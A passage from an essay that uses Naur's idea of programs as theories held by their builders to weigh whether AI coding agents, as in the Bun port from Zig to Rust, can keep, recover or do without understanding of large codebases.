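Naur thought that a program lives in its builders' understanding and dies when they leave. It isn't obvious that anyone ever had that understanding of code written by agents. Carlini designed the tests and the way the agents worked together, but he didn't write the compiler. An agent's grasp of the code usually ends with its session, unless it leaves notes. After the first round, the agents in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment therefore had less to go on than Naur's second compiler group. That group had the code, design notes and the original programmers' advice, and it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure.

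Bun mostly avoided the problem because the agents kept the old structure. Sumner says that anybody who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code, so his team kept its theory of the program. If he had let the agents redesign Bun as they translated it, he might have got a better program that nobody on the team could explain.

Optimists can answer that it no longer matters if a program's theory dies, because agents can read the code again when they need to. Naur thought reviving a dead program was so difficult and costly that people should usually discard it and start again. He was thinking of programmers who need months to learn a large system and forget it when they move on. At about ten tokens per line, the Zig version of Bun came to over five million tokens. The port used 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input. Much of that was new code and error messages, but the total was enough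 to read the whole program about a thousand times, which no human team could do.

If agents can also rewrite the program, a bad design matters less. Until recently, Sumner had assumed that a project like Bun could never change its programming language, but he then changed Bun's in less than two weeks. A company with a tangled codebase might let agents add features until the mess slows them down, then have them rebuild it. At Bun's cost per line, rebuilding ten million lines would cost about $1.6 million, a hundredth of what the FBI lost on the Virtual Case File.

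This answer is stronger than it would have been a year ago, but it depends on having something to check the new version against. Bun had a million checks that worked whatever language it was written in. Many old systems have few tests, and, as Hyrum Wright observed, people rely on behaviour that nobody has written down. An agent that rewrites such a system can either preserve all of its behaviour, including the mistakes, or guess which behaviour was intended.

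An agent rereading code can also recover what it does more easily than why. When Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround in August 2025, they knew the reason for it but didn't know that it was hiding another bug. An agent reading the same lines would have had less information. Companies can reduce this problem by recording the reasons for each change, and agents write such notes and read them all more readily than most people do. Naur would have said that the notes can't hold the whole theory of a program. Pan and colleagues found that agents worked as well from their own correct code as from the developers', without remembering why they had written it. This gives the optimists some support, but those programs were small enough for an agent to read in full before each change.
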